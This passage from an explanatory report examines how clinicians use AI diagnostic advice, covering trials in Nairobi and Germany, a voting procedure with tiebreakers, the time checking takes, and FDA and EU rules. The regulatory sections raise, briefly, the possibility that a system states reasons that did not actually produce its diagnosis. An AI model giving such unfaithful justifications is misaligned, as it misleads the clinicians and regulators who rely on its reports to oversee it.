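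None of the three studies gives a strong reason to prefer one order over the other for accuracy. But recording the clinician's diagnosis before she sees the AI's advice lets a hospital see when the advice changes her mind, and whether the change was for the better. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this order took about a minute longer per case, but the difference could be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

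### Combining judgments without showing advice

Another approach is to have the clinician and the system answer a question independently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this procedure in *Beyond AI advice*. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice.

The researchers simulated this procedure rather than running it with real teams. They paired up answers that people had given without AI help in ten existing datasets, then compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths in the bowel. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

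The gain came from cases in which the AI and the first person disagreed. The table shows how often the final answer was right:

| | Person who received AI advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People tended to stick to their first answer whatever the AI advised. This protected them from wrong advice, but because the AI was usually right, it lost them more right answers than it saved. The procedure is therefore worse than advice at stopping the AI's mistakes, which matters if those mistakes are the dangerous ones.

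The procedure usually kept its advantage when the AI advice came with explanations or other support. It was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses were on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people did barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues also found no clear sign that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The fourth premise of the argument for justifications requires explanations to do this.

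The procedure depends heavily on how good the people are. If their errors are independent of the AI's and the question has two possible answers, its accuracy is:

accuracy = h × s + h × (1 − s) × h + (1 − h) × s × h

Here h is each person's accuracy and s is the system's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the system are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With h = 0.7 and s = 0.8, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%, which is better than a person or the system alone.

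With the figures for the hardest cases in Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO (h = 0.36 and s = 0.83), accuracy is only about 51%. The physician in the earlier example, who received that system's advice and accepted some of it, reached 76%. The 51% is rough because real diagnoses have more than two possible answers, but a weak tiebreaker would clearly lose much of the benefit of a strong system. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled clinicians for the disagreements.

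Some information is lost when nobody exchanges reasons. Suppose the woman's doctor and the system both choose heart failure because an emergency doctor had already written "probable heart failure" in her notes. Their agreement would settle the diagnosis, and nobody would mention the protein in her urine. If they disagreed, the tiebreaker would have to find the urine test independently, even if the system had already found it. A vote also doesn't show which test to order next. A hospital could record both diagnoses independently before showing the reasons, so that a clinician could still learn about a fact she had missed, but Berger and colleagues did not test this approach.

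### An AI checking tool in Nairobi

Few studies have examined such systems in real clinics. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July on one from Kenya, where a clinician named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. Njeri said she would have missed it "on any other day", and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool could not listen to the infant's heart, so the finding still depended on a person hearing the sound.

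In the primary paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. AI Consult used GPT-4o to review notes automatically as the officers typed them, and showed green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns.

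The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

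Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and more often considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the clinical officer had used the tool (odds 1.74 times as high). However, clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so this result does not necessarily show that their own judgment improved.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts and rated the tool's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of the visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 521 of the 716 were decisions to follow the advice only partly or not at all, because officers had followed it fully in only 195 visits. Under-reliance was therefore probably the bigger problem, unlike in many experiments with written cases.

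Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool's output as guidance on diagnosis and treatment, but don't specify whether each alert came with reasons. The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show what reasons would have added. A color helps a busy clinician decide which alert to open, but doesn't give them any reasons to check.

### Certified software that saved time

Prof. Valmed is a language-model system that the EU has certified for medical use since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomized trial of the software that Johannes Knitza and colleagues released as a preprint. It took place outside routine care. 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives their accuracy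 before they used any help:

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first, before any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right diagnosis first, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software saved physicians more than half of the time but made them no more accurate than ordinary searching did. The system alone put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, so physicians had little accuracy to gain by following it. Knitza's team reported signs of substantial over-reliance. Physicians who used the software had an average confidence of 57% in their diagnoses, though only a third were right. Confidence exceeded accuracy in the other group too, so the software was not the only cause of overconfidence.

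Prof. Valmed shows its sources. Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*. They found that its citations often appeared unrelated to the question, and many came from drug information sheets. If the trial's physicians saw similar citations, opening them would have taken time and told them little about the diagnosis. Kremer and colleagues point out that certification concerns safety, risk management and traceability more than accuracy.

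### What checking costs

Suppose a justification makes eight claims and each takes 20 seconds to verify. Checking them all would take 2 minutes 40 seconds per patient, almost a quarter of the median 11-minute visit in the Nairobi trial. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, this would take 80 minutes a day.

Checking can also use up the time that the software saves. In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians using the Prof. Valmed software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the group without it. The 112 seconds saved are enough to verify five claims at 20 seconds each. If the 94 seconds included no checking, verifying eight claims would raise the total to 254 seconds.

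A clinician who can't check everything should start with the claims that would change her decision most if they were wrong. The invented probabilities from the earlier calculation for the woman with swollen ankles show how this works. With all the evidence, her chance of heart failure was 66%. The table shows what it becomes if one claim turns out to be false, assuming that the heart attack accounts for all the weight of her history:

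| Claim that turns out to be false | Chance of heart failure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| She had a heart attack in 2019. | 39% | 27 points lower |
| She has heavy protein in her urine. | 79% | 13 points higher |
| Her heart appears enlarged on the X-ray. | 56% | 10 points lower |

The heart attack ranks first on this measure, and the patient's doctor can check it quickly by opening the cardiology letter or asking her. Asking her can also reveal a mistake in the record itself.

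The order can also depend on how likely each claim is to be wrong and what the doctor will do next. A signed cardiology letter is probably more reliable than a measurement barely above the threshold on an X-ray taken from front to back, so the X-ray may be worth checking before the urine test. If the doctor is going to order a heart ultrasound anyway, she gains little by remeasuring the X-ray. But if she is about to prescribe a drug that requires care in kidney disease, she should check the urine result and the patient's kidney function first.

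Some claims take only a few seconds to check. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician noticed that the system had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician pointed this out, its next reply acknowledged the error. A link to the recorded value beside each claim would make such errors easier to catch.

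The doctor also needs to save some time for facts the justification may leave out, such as the urine test. Briefly checking recent abnormal results would probably help her more than verifying an eighth claim that hardly affects the diagnosis.

### US rules on independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA explains its current interpretation of this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29 that replaced a version from earlier that month.

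Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. The first excludes any software intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the other three. The software must display or analyze medical information, it must support a healthcare professional's decisions, and it must enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The professional must not be intended to rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

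Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates software that fails a criterion as a medical device. Such software is still legal. A program that uses only the woman's notes and published papers could be exempt. If it also measured her heart on the X-ray, it would be a device, however clearly it displayed the measurement. A good justification can help a text-based system qualify for the exemption, but it can't exempt software that analyzes images.

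According to National Law Review, under the guidance the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This is sensible, because a doctor treating a patient who can't breathe won't spend 2 minutes 40 seconds checking eight claims. But the legal test concerns the software's intended use. It does not require evidence that clinicians check anything, and the apparent over-reliance in ALLIANCE suggests that they may not.

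US law doesn't explicitly require faithfulness either. The "basis" for a recommendation could mean whatever produced it, but the FDA, according to Frier Levitt's summary of its guidance, recommends disclosing the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, along with a plain-language account of how the algorithm was developed and validated. A developer could supply all of this, and real evidence from the patient's record, for a system that generates its stated reasons after the diagnosis is fixed.

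### EU rules on transparency and explanation

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs this assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, the new date is December 2, 2027.

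Three articles bear on justifications:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.
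- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organization using the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers most of the separately listed uses, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If a hospital sent an emergency patient home because of an AI triage score, the patient might have a right to an explanation. The woman with swollen ankles would generally not have that right under this article if her doctor had used a diagnostic device.

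None of the three articles explicitly requires the reasons an AI gives for a diagnosis to be the ones that produced it. Article 13 comes closest, since reasons that misrepresent the system could lead a hospital to misinterpret its output. But a developer could probably comply by documenting the system's accuracy and limitations without testing whether its reasons are faithful. Under Article 86, a hospital could accurately explain that a doctor followed an AI score, and why she did, without knowing what led the system to that score.
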